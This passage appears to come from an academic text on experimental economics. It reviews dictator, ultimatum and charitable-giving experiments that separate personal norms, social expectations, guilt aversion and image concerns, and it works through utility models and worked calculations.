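People like to appear consistent, even to themselves, so participants might have acted to match the answers they remembered giving. The four-week gap makes this less likely, especially as they had answered more than 80 questions online. At the end of the laboratory session, they rated their memory of the online part from 1 to 7. The personal-norm weight was no smaller among those who reported remembering little (1.01 for ratings below 4).

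The gap also protects against self-justification, in which people adjust their stated norm to excuse what they have just done. Gavrilets and colleagues found that people's personal norms moved towards their own past actions. Catola and colleagues asked about norms only after the contribution decision, and checked for self-justification by putting the same questions to 104 people who had not played. The averages were similar, and they concluded that self-justification was not a problem.

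The players' average contribution was about the same as their average personal norm, but this doesn't rule out that they adjusted their stated norms to fit their choices. If those who gave little lowered their stated norm and those who gave a lot raised it, the link between norm and choice could have become stronger without changing the average. Measuring the norm well before the choice, as Bašić and Verrina did, is a better safeguard.

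#### Signals to the experimenter

Participants might also have wanted the researchers to think well of them. They could claim high standards online at no cost and then act generously in the laboratory. Their ratings and choices would then be linked even if their real norms had no influence.

To test this, Bašić and Verrina recruited 208 new people. About half repeated the private version of the experiment. The rest took part in a *double-anonymous* version, in which nobody running the study could connect a person's decisions with a face or a name:

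1. The experimenter stayed in a separate control room, with no view of the participants, and put each person's earnings in a sealed envelope marked with a seat number.
2. A randomly chosen participant, who did not play the games, collected the envelopes and handed them out.
3. Participants opened the envelopes in their cubicles and signed the receipts, which the same helper sealed in a large envelope.
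4. The envelope of receipts went unopened to the accounting department.

On average, participants rated the clarity of the procedure at 4.76 out of 5 and their trust that the staff would follow it at 4.56. If signalling had driven the earlier results, the personal-norm weight should have fallen, but it was slightly higher, by 0.14, with a standard error of 0.17. That uncertainty leaves room for a modest signalling effect, but the data are hard to reconcile with signalling accounting for more than about a fifth of the weight.

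This experiment also repeated the private version as a replication. The pooled weights were 0.55 for the social norm and 0.97 for the personal norm, close to the 0.51 and 0.93 in the original private sessions.

#### What remains correlational

Bašić and Verrina assigned sessions to the private or public version at random, so they have good evidence that the prospect of exposure changed people's choices. They did not change anyone's personal norm, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Something else, such as a religious upbringing or a compassionate temperament, could lead a person both to rate sharing highly and to share. We can therefore use the weight of 0.895 to predict the choices of people who already hold different views, but not to predict how much more someone would give if a teacher or a campaign persuaded her that sharing was right.

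The philosopher María Jiménez-Buedo (2026) argues more generally, in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, that relating ratings of appropriateness to choices in a game shows that people's beliefs and actions are coherent, but doesn't make the game an instrument for measuring norms. The beliefs concern specific actions in one artificial situation, so they may reveal little about a person's general idea of fairness. Bašić and Verrina's results partly support this, since the gap between personal and social ratings changed direction when the dictator had earned the money. Their weights describe these four games, and predicting tax evasion or workplace honesty would require measuring the ratings and weights again.

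### A personal norm is only part of a preference

Even a perfect measure of someone's personal norm would not show what she prefers. Bašić and Verrina compare the difference to that between what people think they should do and what they want to do, as when someone believes she ought to go to the gym but would rather stay on the sofa. In their equation, the personal norm is one of three factors that determine which action she prefers.

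Her personal preference corresponds most closely to the money and personal-norm terms together. The table applies the weights for the dictator game to the average ratings of two actions. Higher numbers are better, but they can only be compared within a row.

| What counts | Keep €10 | Split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Personal norm only (the rating itself) | −0.74 | 0.78 |
| Money and personal norm | 6.58 | 4.93 |
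| Money and both norms, in private | 5.85 | 5.55 |
| Money and both norms, in public | 4.58 | 6.68 |

A person with these average ratings thinks it is right to split the money and wrong to keep it. Once her interest in the money is included, she prefers to keep it. The social norm weakens that preference in private and reverses it in public. A value learner that treated her ratings or her public choices as her preference would conclude that she wants to split, although in this model she splits only because others will know.

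The second row still describes her preference incompletely, because the equation has no term for altruism or a dislike of inequality. If people with those tastes also tend to rate sharing highly, the personal-norm weight will include part of the effect of those tastes.

Some of it may also end up in the money weight. In the dictator game, every euro the dictator keeps is a euro the recipient loses, so *m* measures how much more she values a euro for herself than for the recipient. A generous person and a person who cares little about money could have the same *m*. To distinguish them, the researcher would need a game in which the dictator can raise the recipient's earnings without changing her own.

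## Changing what people expect of others

Bašić and Verrina compared people who already held different beliefs, and such people may differ in other ways too. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same money and choice, then randomly leading some people to expect generosity from others and some to expect selfishness. If those who expect generosity give more, at least some of them do so because of what they expect.

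This inference requires fixed payoffs, because otherwise people might be responding to the money. The test can then separate a dislike of inequality from sensitivity to a norm, which look identical in an ordinary dictator game.

### Running an information experiment

1. Have an initial set of people make the decision for real money, and ask them what one should do. Their choices and opinions become the information for later participants.
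2. Pick out true results that point in different directions, such as one session in which most people shared and another in which most did not.
3. Assign new participants to these results at random. Word the messages alike, so that the groups differ only in what they learn.
4. Measure expectations afterwards, with a bonus for correct guesses. Ask about both what others do and what others approve of, even if the message covered only one.
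5. Compare the choices of everyone assigned to each message, including people whose beliefs did not change. Dropping those people would undo the random assignment, since the ones who remain may be more trusting or more attentive.

The selection in step 2 needs some defence, because experimental economists do not allow researchers to deceive participants. Bicchieri and colleagues argue that selection is not deception if every message describes something that really happened. Still, a result from one session may be unusual, and participants may ignore it if they suspect that someone picked it out, though step 4 shows whether they believed it.

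Because belief questions can themselves affect choices, researchers can run the experiment both with and without them and check whether the choices differ.

### When behaviour and approval conflict

Bicchieri and Xiao used this method to find out which matters more to dictators, what others do or what others think one should do. The dictators had $10 and seven ways to divide it, none of which let them keep everything. Before choosing, they learned what 60% of the dictators in an earlier session had done, what 60% had said dictators should do, or both:

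| Group | What most earlier dictators did | What most said one should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fair behaviour | Gave $4 or $5 | (no information) |
| Selfish behaviour | Gave $1 or $2 | (no information) |
| Fair opinion | (no information) | Give $4 or $5 |
| Selfish opinion | (no information) | Give $1 or $2 |
| Conflict: fair behaviour, selfish opinion | Gave $4 or $5 | Give $1 or $2 |
| Conflict: selfish behaviour, fair opinion | Gave $1 or $2 | Give $4 or $5 |

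The messages strongly influenced dictators' expectations, and more dictators split the money fairly after a message about fairness than after one about selfishness. In a statistical analysis, dictators' stated beliefs about what others would do predicted their choices when the two kinds of information conflicted. Their beliefs about what others would approve of had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for expected behaviour. Bicchieri and colleagues estimate that when the share of others a dictator expects to choose fairly rises from 45% to 50%, her probability of choosing fairly rises by about 6%.

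Other researchers often cite this experiment as showing that people are influenced more by what they expect others to do than by what they expect others to approve of. The comparison between randomly assigned groups supports this less than the analysis of beliefs does. Raihani and McAuliffe (2014), in *Dictator Game Giving*, note that the two conflict groups did not differ in how many dictators split the money fairly. If only expected behaviour mattered, the group that heard about fair behaviour should have been fairer, unless both groups came to expect about the same behaviour. That could have happened if hearing that most people approve of sharing raised a dictator's estimate of how many share. Alternatively, both expectations may matter about equally, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

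The analysis of beliefs also benefits less from random assignment. Researchers assigned the messages at random, but two dictators who read the same message could still form different beliefs. A dictator who plans to keep $9 has a motive to believe that others do the same.

Raihani and McAuliffe ran an experiment with 1,200 American dictators, who each had $1 to divide online. Some read that most people gave at least 20 cents, or at least 50 cents, depending on their group. Others read a suggestion to give at least 20 cents, or at least 50. Two control groups read irrelevant facts about the ages of the website's users, which included the number 20 or 50, in case simply seeing a larger number made people give more. The result was roughly the opposite of Bicchieri and Xiao's. A suggestion made people more likely to give at least the stated amount, but information about what most people gave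 did not.

The experiment's suggestion had no named author, so dictators may have taken it for the researchers' own wish rather than an expectation among their peers. The data were also noisy. In the control group that read a fact containing the number 20, 48% gave at least half, compared with 38% in the group that read one containing the number 50, although neither fact was related to giving. With about 200 people in each group, a ten-point gap between two messages is weak evidence that one kind of norm is stronger.

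Results outside the dictator game are just as mixed. In studies that Raihani and McAuliffe review, adolescents ate more fruit after learning how much their peers ate, but not after learning how much their peers thought they should eat. People said they would save more for retirement after hearing that an expert advised it than after hearing that most employees did it. But an expert's advice also suggests that saving is wise, so the savings study does not isolate the effect of a normative expectation either.

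### Changing beliefs about approval alone

d’Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Social Norms with Private Values*, gave participants information only about what other people considered right. Their dictators had €10, and the experimenters doubled whatever they gave. Doubling makes the right choice less obvious. Giving €3 leaves the two players almost equal (€7 and €6), giving €5 splits the original money in half, and giving all €10 produces the largest total. In a preliminary test with 400 people, this version produced more varied opinions than the other dictator games they tried.

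Before choosing, each participant saw a distribution of pilot-study answers about what the dictator should give. One group saw a default distribution, a second saw one with a lower average but the same spread, and a third saw one with the same average but a wider spread.

The economists based their predictions on a model in which giving too little compared with the norm is unpleasant. If everyone agrees that the right gift is *N*, the dictator picks the gift *x* that makes this total cost as small as possible:

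*W = x + (N − x)² / 2θ*

The first part is the money she gives up, and the second is her discomfort at falling short. A higher *θ* means she cares less about the norm. Her best choice is to give *x = N − θ*, or nothing if that is negative. If *θ* is 2, she gives €3 when everyone thinks €5 is right and €2 when everyone thinks €4 is right.

The full model adds what the dictator expects others to do and her own view of what is right. It also assumes that the more other people disagree with one another, the less their views influence her relative to her own. Suppose others think on average that €5 is right. A dictator who privately favours €8 should give more when she learns that opinions vary widely, and one who privately favours €2 should give less. The average gift may hardly change, but gifts should vary more.

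The choices fitted both predictions. Dictators who saw the lower average gave less than those who saw the default. Those who saw the wider spread gave about the same on average, but their gifts varied more. The similar average counts against the idea that people treat disagreement mainly as an excuse to keep money, since they would then have given less. The greater variation is less conclusive evidence that dictators followed their private views, because a dictator who sees answers scattered from €0 to €10 might regard any gift as defensible. A more direct test would measure private views beforehand and check whether each dictator's gift moved towards the amount she personally thought right.

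This finding is compatible with Bicchieri and Xiao's, because the participants received no information about what earlier dictators had done. Beliefs about approval may guide people when nothing contradicts them and lose influence when people learn that others ignore the norm. Kölle and Quercia (2021), in *The influence of empirical and normative expectations on cooperation*, found something similar without telling participants what others had done. Participants played a game in groups of four, where each token a player put into a common fund returned half a token to every member. People who were not playing rated contributing everything as most appropriate but correctly expected players to contribute only about half, so the ratings did not predict average contributions in this game.

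The same players also stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. The raters considered it most appropriate to match the others, and expected most players to do so. In this version, money and appropriateness together predicted contributions well. The comparison suggests that approval matters more when people expect others to comply. But the players also faced less uncertainty, which may have contributed to the better prediction.

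### Hiding options from the other player

Researchers can also change expectations without telling people anything about other participants. *Behaving as expected* (Bicchieri and Chavez, 2010) used an ultimatum game, in which a responder can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. The proposer could offer $5 out of $10, offer $2, or let a coin decide between those two offers. When the experimenters changed what responders knew about these options, both the proposers' behaviour and people's views of what was fair changed.

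The coin matters because people can reasonably call it fair, even though it favours the proposer on average. A responder who doesn't know about the coin cannot expect the proposer to use it. The proposer has the same options whether or not the responder knows about it, so a change in her choice suggests that she was influenced by what she believed the responder would consider fair.

However, the ultimatum game does not keep expected payoffs fixed. A proposer who cares only about money should offer $5 if she thinks the responder is more than 37.5% likely to reject $2, since $8 × 0.625 is $5. Bicchieri and colleagues report that in one version of this game, 52% of proposers expected most responders to reject a deliberate $2 offer, but only 22% expected this if the coin had produced the offer. In fact, 25% of responders rejected the deliberate offer and none rejected the coin's. Hiding an option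 can therefore change a proposer's fear of rejection as well as her idea of what the responder considers fair. A dictator game avoids this problem because the recipient cannot reject the offer.

The game also shows why researchers should not treat people's stated beliefs as independent of their interests. In *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, Bicchieri and Chavez found a self-serving bias in how people interpreted the fairness norm. Proposers guessed on average that 79% of responders would call the coin flip fair, whereas 52% did. Of the proposers, 44% chose the flip. Comparing beliefs with choices alone could not have shown whether proposers flipped the coin because they thought it acceptable or thought it acceptable because they wanted to flip it.

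### Correcting mistaken beliefs in Saudi Arabia

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested the method on the young Saudi husbands who underestimated other men's support for women working outside the home. They told a random group of the husbands how many other men in the study approved, and gave the rest no information. The informed husbands were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

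The result suggests that some husbands had held back because of what they thought other men believed. It is unusually strong evidence that pluralistic ignorance can affect behaviour, because most of the husbands already approved of women working. But applications and interviews are weaker evidence about employment, since getting a job also depends on employers, transport and childcare.

d’Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Partial Norms*, an earlier version of their paper, note two differences from their own experiment. First, other people could observe what the husbands did, so the effect may come from concern about their public image. A husband might have stopped fearing gossip, or he might have thought that his neighbours were entitled to an opinion and learned that it was a favourable one. Second, only one group received information. The effect therefore combines what the husbands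 learned with the experience of being given a fact about women's work by researchers. If the other group had received a different true fact on the same subject, the comparison would have isolated the content better.

### What else a message can change

#### The other expectation

People usually expect common behaviour to be approved of, and vice versa, so a message about what others do or what they approve of tends to change beliefs about both. In the experiment with doubled gifts, information about what people considered right changed beliefs about approval most, but it also changed what participants expected others to do.

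Suppose two messages have these effects, in percentage points, compared with a neutral message (the numbers are invented):

| Message | Expected sharing | Expected approval of sharing | People who share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others share | +20 | +10 | +12 |
| Most others approve of sharing | +10 | +20 | +9 |

If we credited each message only to the expectation it was about, a one-point rise in expected sharing would seem to add 12/20 = 0.6 points to actual sharing, and a one-point rise in expected approval 9/20 = 0.45. These figures count the same influences twice. Let *e* be the true effect of a one-point rise in expected sharing and *n* the true effect of a one-point rise in expected approval. Then

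*20e + 10n = 12*
*10e + 20n = 9*,

which gives *e* = 0.5 and *n* = 0.2. Approval matters less than half as much as it first seemed to.

This calculation works only if the messages change choices through these two beliefs alone, the effects add together, and the messages change the two beliefs in different proportions. If the second message had raised expected sharing by 20 points and expected approval by 10, just as the first did, we could not solve for *e* and *n*. Giving people both kinds of information at once helps keep the proportions different, because someone who has been told directly what others think has less reason to infer it from what others do.

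#### The recipient's expectation

A dictator who learns that most people share may conclude that her recipient expects a gift, and give to avoid disappointing him. Economists call this motive *guilt aversion*. It concerns what the affected person thinks will happen, whereas a normative expectation concerns what others think one ought to do. A waiter may expect no tip from a known miser and still believe that the miser ought to leave one.

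Danilov, Khalmetski and Sliwka (2021), in *Descriptive Norms and Guilt Aversion*, show that researchers cannot tell guilt from imitation by revealing only one piece of information. One version of their model gives a person who transfers a share *a* of her money the utility

*u = K − a − G × max(0, E − a) − C × max(0, N − a)*,

where *K* is a constant, *E* is what the recipient expects and *N* is what others give on average. *G* and *C* measure how much she minds falling short of each.

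Suppose *G* is zero, so she never feels guilt, but *C* is above 1, so she gives whatever she thinks the average is. She estimates 20% at first, then learns that her recipient expects 40%. He may know something about how people usually behave, so she raises her estimate to 30% and gives 30%. She seems to want to avoid disappointing him, but his expectation matters to her only as evidence about other people. The reverse problem arises for someone who feels guilt but has no interest in what others do.

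The solution is to tell her both facts. If she knows the true average is 20%, the recipient's hope of 40% tells her almost nothing more about what others give, so any remaining response to it is probably guilt. Danilov and colleagues told dictators both facts and found that both affected giving, but the average gift had the stronger effect. Dictators also responded selectively to the recipient's expectation, using a low one as an excuse to give less. A very high expectation also tended to reduce gifts, perhaps because it seemed unreasonable.

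In a second experiment, dictators saw what their own recipient expected and what another dictator's recipient expected. Both expectations are equally good evidence about how people usually behave, but a dictator can disappoint only her own recipient. Her own recipient's expectation again affected her gift, and there was little sign that she treated the other recipient's expectation as information about a norm. Guilt therefore seems to influence giving separately from imitation.

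This matters for Raihani and McAuliffe's experiment because dictators who read that most people gave 50 cents were told that the recipient would see the same message. Not showing the recipient the message, and telling the dictator so, would weaken this connection.

Other people's expectations can affect someone in private through motives other than guilt. *Facing expectations* also considers the wish for social esteem. Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015), in *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, distinguish guilt from the feeling that others' expectations are legitimate. They measured both kinds of expectation in a game in which one player could exploit another's trust, and conclude that perceived legitimacy can lead a significant number of people to comply even when it leaves them worse off. However, they identified this motive by checking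 which kind of expectation was associated with cooperation, so their evidence for it is partly correlational.

#### The person's own view

Someone who hears that most people think €5 is the right amount to give may come to agree. Her giving would then follow her new personal norm, and it might continue even if she later learned that the others had stopped approving. In *Partial Norms*, d'Adda and colleagues report that the information they gave participants shifted participants' own views as well as their beliefs about others.

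This is probably more common outside the laboratory, because other people's behaviour is often evidence about what works. A father who learns that most girls in the village finish school may conclude that schooling pays. Researchers can measure personal norms after the message to see whether they changed. Because asking might affect the decision, they can ask a separate group who received the same message but did not have to choose.

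Danilov and colleagues' comparison between two recipients suggests another design. A researcher could tell some fathers what families in their own village think, and others what equally well-informed families far away think. Both messages are evidence about the merits of schooling, but only the neighbours' views create a social expectation. If the neighbours' views have a larger effect on the fathers' decisions, persuasion alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The design depends on fathers trusting the two sets of families equally, which the researcher would have to check.

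#### What the researcher seems to want

Participants may also read a message as a hint about what the researchers want. If researchers tell a person that most others share, just before she decides whether to share, she can easily guess that they would like her to do the same. If she shares to please them, the experiment will overstate the influence of her peers.

Comparing two true messages is better than comparing a message with silence, because every participant then knows that the researchers considered the subject worth mentioning. Bicchieri and Xiao's selfish messages help for the same reason. If the dictators who saw them were only trying to please the researchers, they must have thought the researchers wanted selfishness. That is possible, so the comparison reduces the risk that participants are acting to please the researchers but doesn't remove it. Later behaviour outside the study,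 such as the Saudi wives' job applications, is harder to explain this way.

#### What other people earn

Telling a dictator what other dictators did also tells her what they earned. If she dislikes earning less than her peers, she may keep $9 after learning that they did, even if she thinks they were wrong and doesn't care what anyone expects of her. *The importance of peers for compliance with norms of fair sharing* (Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo, 2017) mentions this wish to equalise earnings as one reason people's choices may resemble their peers' without any norm. This explanation applies less to messages about opinions, because an opinion about what dictators should do doesn't directly reveal what they earned.

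### When a message has no effect

Behaviour may stay the same because people have an unconditional preference, because they never believed the message, or because they already expected the same thing. The belief questions in step 4 can detect the last two.

A message can also move different people in opposite directions. In an energy-saving experiment with 287 American households, which Raihani and McAuliffe describe, families who learned that they used more energy than their neighbours cut back, while families who learned that they used less began to use more. Adding a smiling or sad face to show approval or disapproval removed the second effect. In the average for all households, the two reactions would have partly cancelled out. Some studies measure beliefs before the message, which lets researchers analyse people who overestimated separately from people who underestimated.

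Even people who start with the same belief can react differently. In experiments by Gächter and colleagues with 850 people, two dictators each had £12 and could give up to £4 to the same recipient. The second dictator saw the first one's gift before choosing. Raters judged a small second gift more appropriate when the first was also small. Yet on average, the first gift had no effect on the second. Some second dictators gave more when the first had given more, some gave less, and some did not react.

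Those who gave less may have thought that the recipient already had enough. In a version without the first dictator, the recipient started with a random amount, and dictators gave less when that amount was larger. A generous peer could therefore have had two effects that offset each other, setting a good example and making the recipient less needy. In this design the peer's behaviour also changed the payoffs, which information experiments are designed to avoid.

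Conditional preferences can also go undetected when a message does not move expectations past a person's threshold. Suppose a woman shares money only if she expects at least 70% of others to share, and a message raises her expectation from 40% to 60%. She keeps the money both times, just as someone who would never share does. A man with the same expectations who shares whenever he expects at least 20% of others to do so gives both times, and looks like someone who would share regardless. Both have conditional preferences, but neither threshold lies between 40% and 60%. Asking people to choose for several levels of compliance, as in the red-light experiment, would reveal these preferences.

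Changing one expectation may not be enough either, since a conditional follower in Bicchieri's sense follows a norm only if she holds both. To conclude that a dictator's preference is unconditional, a researcher would have to raise and lower both expectations over a wide range, for people whose opinions matter to the dictator.

Choosing not to find out how others behave also doesn't show that someone is indifferent to it. *Words or deeds?* (Xiao and Bicchieri, 2012) let dictators choose whether to find out what others had done or what others thought. Most looked when the information was free, and they were equally likely to choose either kind. But more than 80% would not pay even a very small amount for it. They may not have cared, or they may have thought they already knew. Some may have preferred not to find out, in case the answer made it harder to keep the money.

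## Removing observers and offering a way out

A message about other people changes what a dictator believes the norm is. Without changing that belief, researchers can also vary whether anyone will know that she broke the norm, or whether she has to make the choice at all. If she gives less when nobody can see, or leaves when she can, part of her generosity depended on being seen or being asked. The experiments do not support treating her private choice as her true preference.

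### Hiding a low gift behind chance

Bašić and Verrina compared private choices with choices that people expected to read aloud. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, varied visibility by degrees. Their dictators had $20 to divide with another student, but sometimes a random draw set the division instead. The recipient saw the outcome but never learned whether the dictator or the draw had decided it. The more often the draw decided, the more easily a dictator who chose to give little could pass for one who had no choice.

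The draw decided the outcome with a probability of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, and every dictator made choices for all four probabilities. For 30 pairs, the draw gave the recipient $0 or $20 with equal chances, and for another 29 pairs, $1 or $19. The draw had to be equally likely to favour either side because people in pilot sessions tended to compensate for a biased draw when the choice was theirs. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and what each recipient got.

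These are the choices of the 29 dictators whose draw could produce a $1 gift:

| Gift | Draw never decides | Draw decides 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | 10% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| $10 | 69% | 34% |
| Any other amount | 11% | 8% |

In the group whose draw gave $0 or $20, nobody gave $1 at any of the four probabilities. So a $1 gift had little appeal in itself, and dictators chose it only when they could blame it on chance. That excuse was plausible. When the draw could give $1 and decided the outcome 75% of the time, it produced a $1 gift in 37.5% of cases. Dictators decided the other 25%, and 48% of them chose $1, which added another 12%. A recipient who knew these figures and received $1 should have thought it about 76% likely that the gift came from the draw.

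Andreoni and Bernheim explain the results with a model in which a dictator who gives a share *x* of the money has utility

*U = F(1 − x, m) + tG(x − ½)*.

*F* is the value she puts on the share she keeps and on her social image *m*, *t* is how much she cares about fairness, and *G* is highest at an equal split. Her image is what observers infer about *t* from her gift.

If people did not care about their image, hardly anyone should give exactly half. Keeping slightly more than half makes the division only negligibly less fair, so the extra money is worth it. Fehr and Schmidt's model avoids this conclusion only by assuming that people's dislike of inequality rises abruptly from the point of equality.

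When dictators care about looking fair, those who value fairness more can show it by giving more, up to half. Giving more than half would be less fair than an equal split, so the most fair-minded dictators cannot distinguish themselves further and all give half. Giving slightly less than half makes little sense because the small gain is not worth looking selfish. This matches the usual pattern in dictator games, where many people give exactly half and few give just under it.

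However, the 34% who still split equally in the last column may have cared about their image. The draw never produced a $10 gift, so a recipient who got $10 knew that the dictator had chosen it. Dictators who split equally therefore still got full credit, even though the draw removed much of the blame for a low gift. The experiment can't show how many people would share if nobody could ever find out.

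### Paying to leave unseen

In the main experiments of *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, 2012), dictators could decline to play. If they did, they received $10, and the other person got nothing and never learned that a game had been possible. Playing and keeping everything led to the same payoffs for both people. Yet when dictators could leave, a majority did, and average sharing fell by about half. Lazear and colleagues conclude that some people share reluctantly and would prefer to avoid the opportunity to share.

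A free exit does not show how much people want to leave. It may also attract selfish dictators, who lose nothing by taking it. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, therefore charged for it:

1. The dictator divided $10, knowing that the recipient would see her instructions.
2. Before the recipient heard anything, the experimenters offered her $9 to stop. If she accepted, the recipient got nothing and never learned of the game.
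3. Other dictators received the same offer in a private game, where the recipient would never know about the division. Any gift reached him as an unexplained addition to his pay for another task.

A dictator who cares only about the final amounts should not take the $9 and leave, because a selfish dictator can keep $10 and a generous one can keep $9 and give the other dollar away. Yet 20 of 61 dictators left the ordinary game, including 17 of the 43 who had already decided to give something. In the private game, only 1 of 24 left.

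This comparison rules out several explanations for why dictators left, because the two games differed only in what the recipient would know. Dictators could have had the same reasons to leave in the private game if they wanted to escape responsibility for the division, wanted fewer options, or took the offer as a hint from the experimenters.

Dana and colleagues suggest a simple model of a dictator who gives *g* and thinks her recipient expects *E*:

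*u = 10 − g − α|E − g|*

The last term is her discomfort at departing from his expectation, and *α* is how strongly she feels it. Suppose she thinks he expects $5. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 5*α* to her, giving $5 is worth 5, and leaving is worth 9, since a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. If *α* is above 0.2, she pays to leave when she can. When she has to play, she gives nothing if *α* is between 0.2 and 1, and $5 if it is above 1.

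In this model, everyone who cares enough to share should take the exit. But 26 of the 43 who planned to give stayed and gave, so they must have valued something that leaving could not provide. They may have wanted the recipient to have the money, believed that sharing was right, or wanted his good opinion. In the private game, 13 of the 24 dictators gave something, which suggests motives besides his opinion. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game run alongside it, but with such small groups the difference could easily be due to chance.

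A dictator's choice to leave also doesn't show whether she wanted to avoid guilt or protect her image. A recipient who never hears of the game is not disappointed and does not think badly of her, so either motive could explain her choice.

Dana and colleagues compare their results with an earlier field study in which a Black caller telephoned white liberals and conservatives, apparently by mistake. He tried to explain that he had used his last dime and to ask them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if he managed to ask, but also more likely to hang up before he could. A researcher who counted only the calls in which he made the request would have overestimated how much liberals wanted to help.

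### Warning people that a fundraiser is coming

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) used advance notice to separate people who like giving from people who dislike refusing. Fundraisers visited 7,668 households near Chicago for either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity in another state. According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, 3,166 households had no warning, and 3,432 found a flyer on the door the day before, giving the hour of the visit. Another 1,070 got a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

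The two motives lead to opposite predictions about the effect of a flyer. People who enjoy giving would make sure they are at home, so the flyer should increase both the number who open the door and the number who give. Some who have to be out would send a donation instead. People who give only because they find it hard to refuse would stay away from the door and would not send anything. A tick-box makes avoiding the fundraiser almost effortless, so it should reduce their giving further but not affect people who want to give.

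Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this by 9% and the flyer with a box by 23%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, possibly because some donors stayed in while others stayed away. The flyer with a box reduced the share of households that gave by 28% for the hospital, from a base of 7%, and by 40% for the other charity, from a base of 5%. Each drop is about two percentage points, or roughly 20 donors in a group of 1,070, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the exact percentages.

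Gift sizes provide further evidence. In DellaVigna and colleagues' model, the discomfort of refusing shrinks as the gift grows and disappears once the gift is large enough, so only a wish to give can explain larger gifts. With the tick-box, gifts of up to $10 became less common. Larger gifts became slightly more common, but the increase was not statistically significant.

To estimate the discomfort in dollars, the economists had to know how much effort people will make to be at home or away. In a separate experiment, surveyors visited 11,900 households and offered $0, $5 or $10 for a survey of 5 or 10 minutes. More people came to the door when a flyer advertised better pay or a shorter survey. The economists could use this response to convert changes in behaviour into dollars, and apply the same rate to people who avoided fundraisers. They estimate that refusing in person was as unpleasant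 as losing $3.75 when the request was for the hospital and $1.44 when it was for the other charity, though the second figure is only marginally significant. They also estimate that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit, and that a visit for the hospital left the average household $1.10 worse off, while the charity gained only 24 cents per household after costs. These figures depend on the model, but they illustrate how a donation can be a poor sign that the donor is glad to have been asked.

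DellaVigna and colleagues considered other explanations. The flyer might have made the charities look less deserving, but that should have reduced large gifts too. People might have wanted to donate without spending time with a fundraiser, but only one household gave by post or online. This evidence is limited, because someone willing to give $5 at the door may not bother to post it. The results also cover only the extra gifts prompted by a visit, and the same households may give much more to other charities because they want to.

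### Does a private choice show what someone really wants?

Twelve per cent of the households offered a tick-box used it, although the fundraiser and perhaps the neighbours could see the tick. These households may have found ticking the box less shameful than refusing face to face. Krupka and Weber's raters made a similar distinction. They scored leaving Lazear and colleagues' game with $10 at −0.07, compared with −0.82 for playing and keeping $10, and −0.80 for keeping $10 in the standard game, which has no exit. The dictator gets $10 in all three cases, so leaving is subject to its own, much milder norm.

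A dictator can therefore leave without caring any less about norms or any more about money. Krupka and Weber estimated weights of 0.811 for money and 2.304 for the norm from Lazear and colleagues' data. An equal split scores about 0.87 with or without an exit, so the differences in utility are:

- keeping $10 instead of splitting equally, in the standard game: (0.811 × 5) − (2.304 × 1.67) = 0.21
- leaving with $10 instead of splitting equally: (0.811 × 5) − (2.304 × 0.94) = 1.89

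The odds of keeping over splitting are exp(0.21), or 1.2, and the odds of leaving over splitting are exp(1.89), or 6.6. The same person, with the same weights, is nearly undecided in the first case and very likely to leave in the second.

The average of −0.07 also obscures disagreement among raters. "Somewhat inappropriate" was the most common rating, but many raters chose others. Raters may have judged leaving mildly because the other person never finds out. If so, the exit changes both the audience and the norm, and the fall in sharing can't be attributed to either change alone. Asking people to rate an exit that the other person will later hear about would help separate the two effects.

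Privacy doesn't remove norms that people have internalized. In Bašić and Verrina's experiment, personal norms predicted private choices about as well as public ones. Krupka and Weber's dictators also chose unseen, and their choices still varied with the ratings. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, went further and compared a double-blind game with one whose recipients did not know they were in an experiment. Andreoni and Bernheim cite this work as evidence that what a recipient might infer has little effect once the recipient is sufficiently remote from the dictator. A dictator who gives to such a recipient may care about the recipient's welfare or may be following an internalized rule, and the gift looks the same in both cases.

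A participant also wants to protect her opinion of herself. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, the dictators who left the other person's payoff hidden may have done so to keep thinking of themselves as fair. But Krupka and Weber could predict the main features of this result from appropriateness ratings, so staying ignorant may, like leaving the game, just be a more acceptable way to take the money.

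An audience might also make some people less generous than they want to be. Some of Dana and colleagues' participants said afterwards that one ought to keep all $10 and that others expected this. A person who believes this but would like to share might keep the money in public and give some away in private.

Offering a way out raises another problem, because whether someone takes it reveals a preference between situations. Suppose a man crosses the street to avoid a beggar but gives a dollar whenever one stops him. He prefers not being asked to being asked and giving, but that doesn't mean he would rather refuse once asked. Both choices reflect his preferences, and we can't treat one as truer than the other unless we decide which situation matters.

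Researchers also have to account for who stays when others leave. In *Sorting of trustees*, Feess and Kerzenmacher (2023) offered an exit to people deciding how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it. According to the paper's subtitle, "the good and the bad stay in the game". If the people who leave are reluctant sharers, those who stay will look more sharply divided into generous and selfish people than the population is.

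Each comparison does answer a narrower question:

| Comparison | What the difference identifies |
|---|---|
| Low gifts that chance could or could not explain | How much dictators give to avoid blame for a low gift |
| Sharing with and without a free exit | How much sharing depends on having to face the choice |
| Paid exit from a known game and from a private one | Whether people will pay to keep the recipient from knowing |
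| Giving after a plain flyer and after one with a tick-box | How much giving stops when avoiding the request becomes easy |

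## Testing conditional preferences with vignettes

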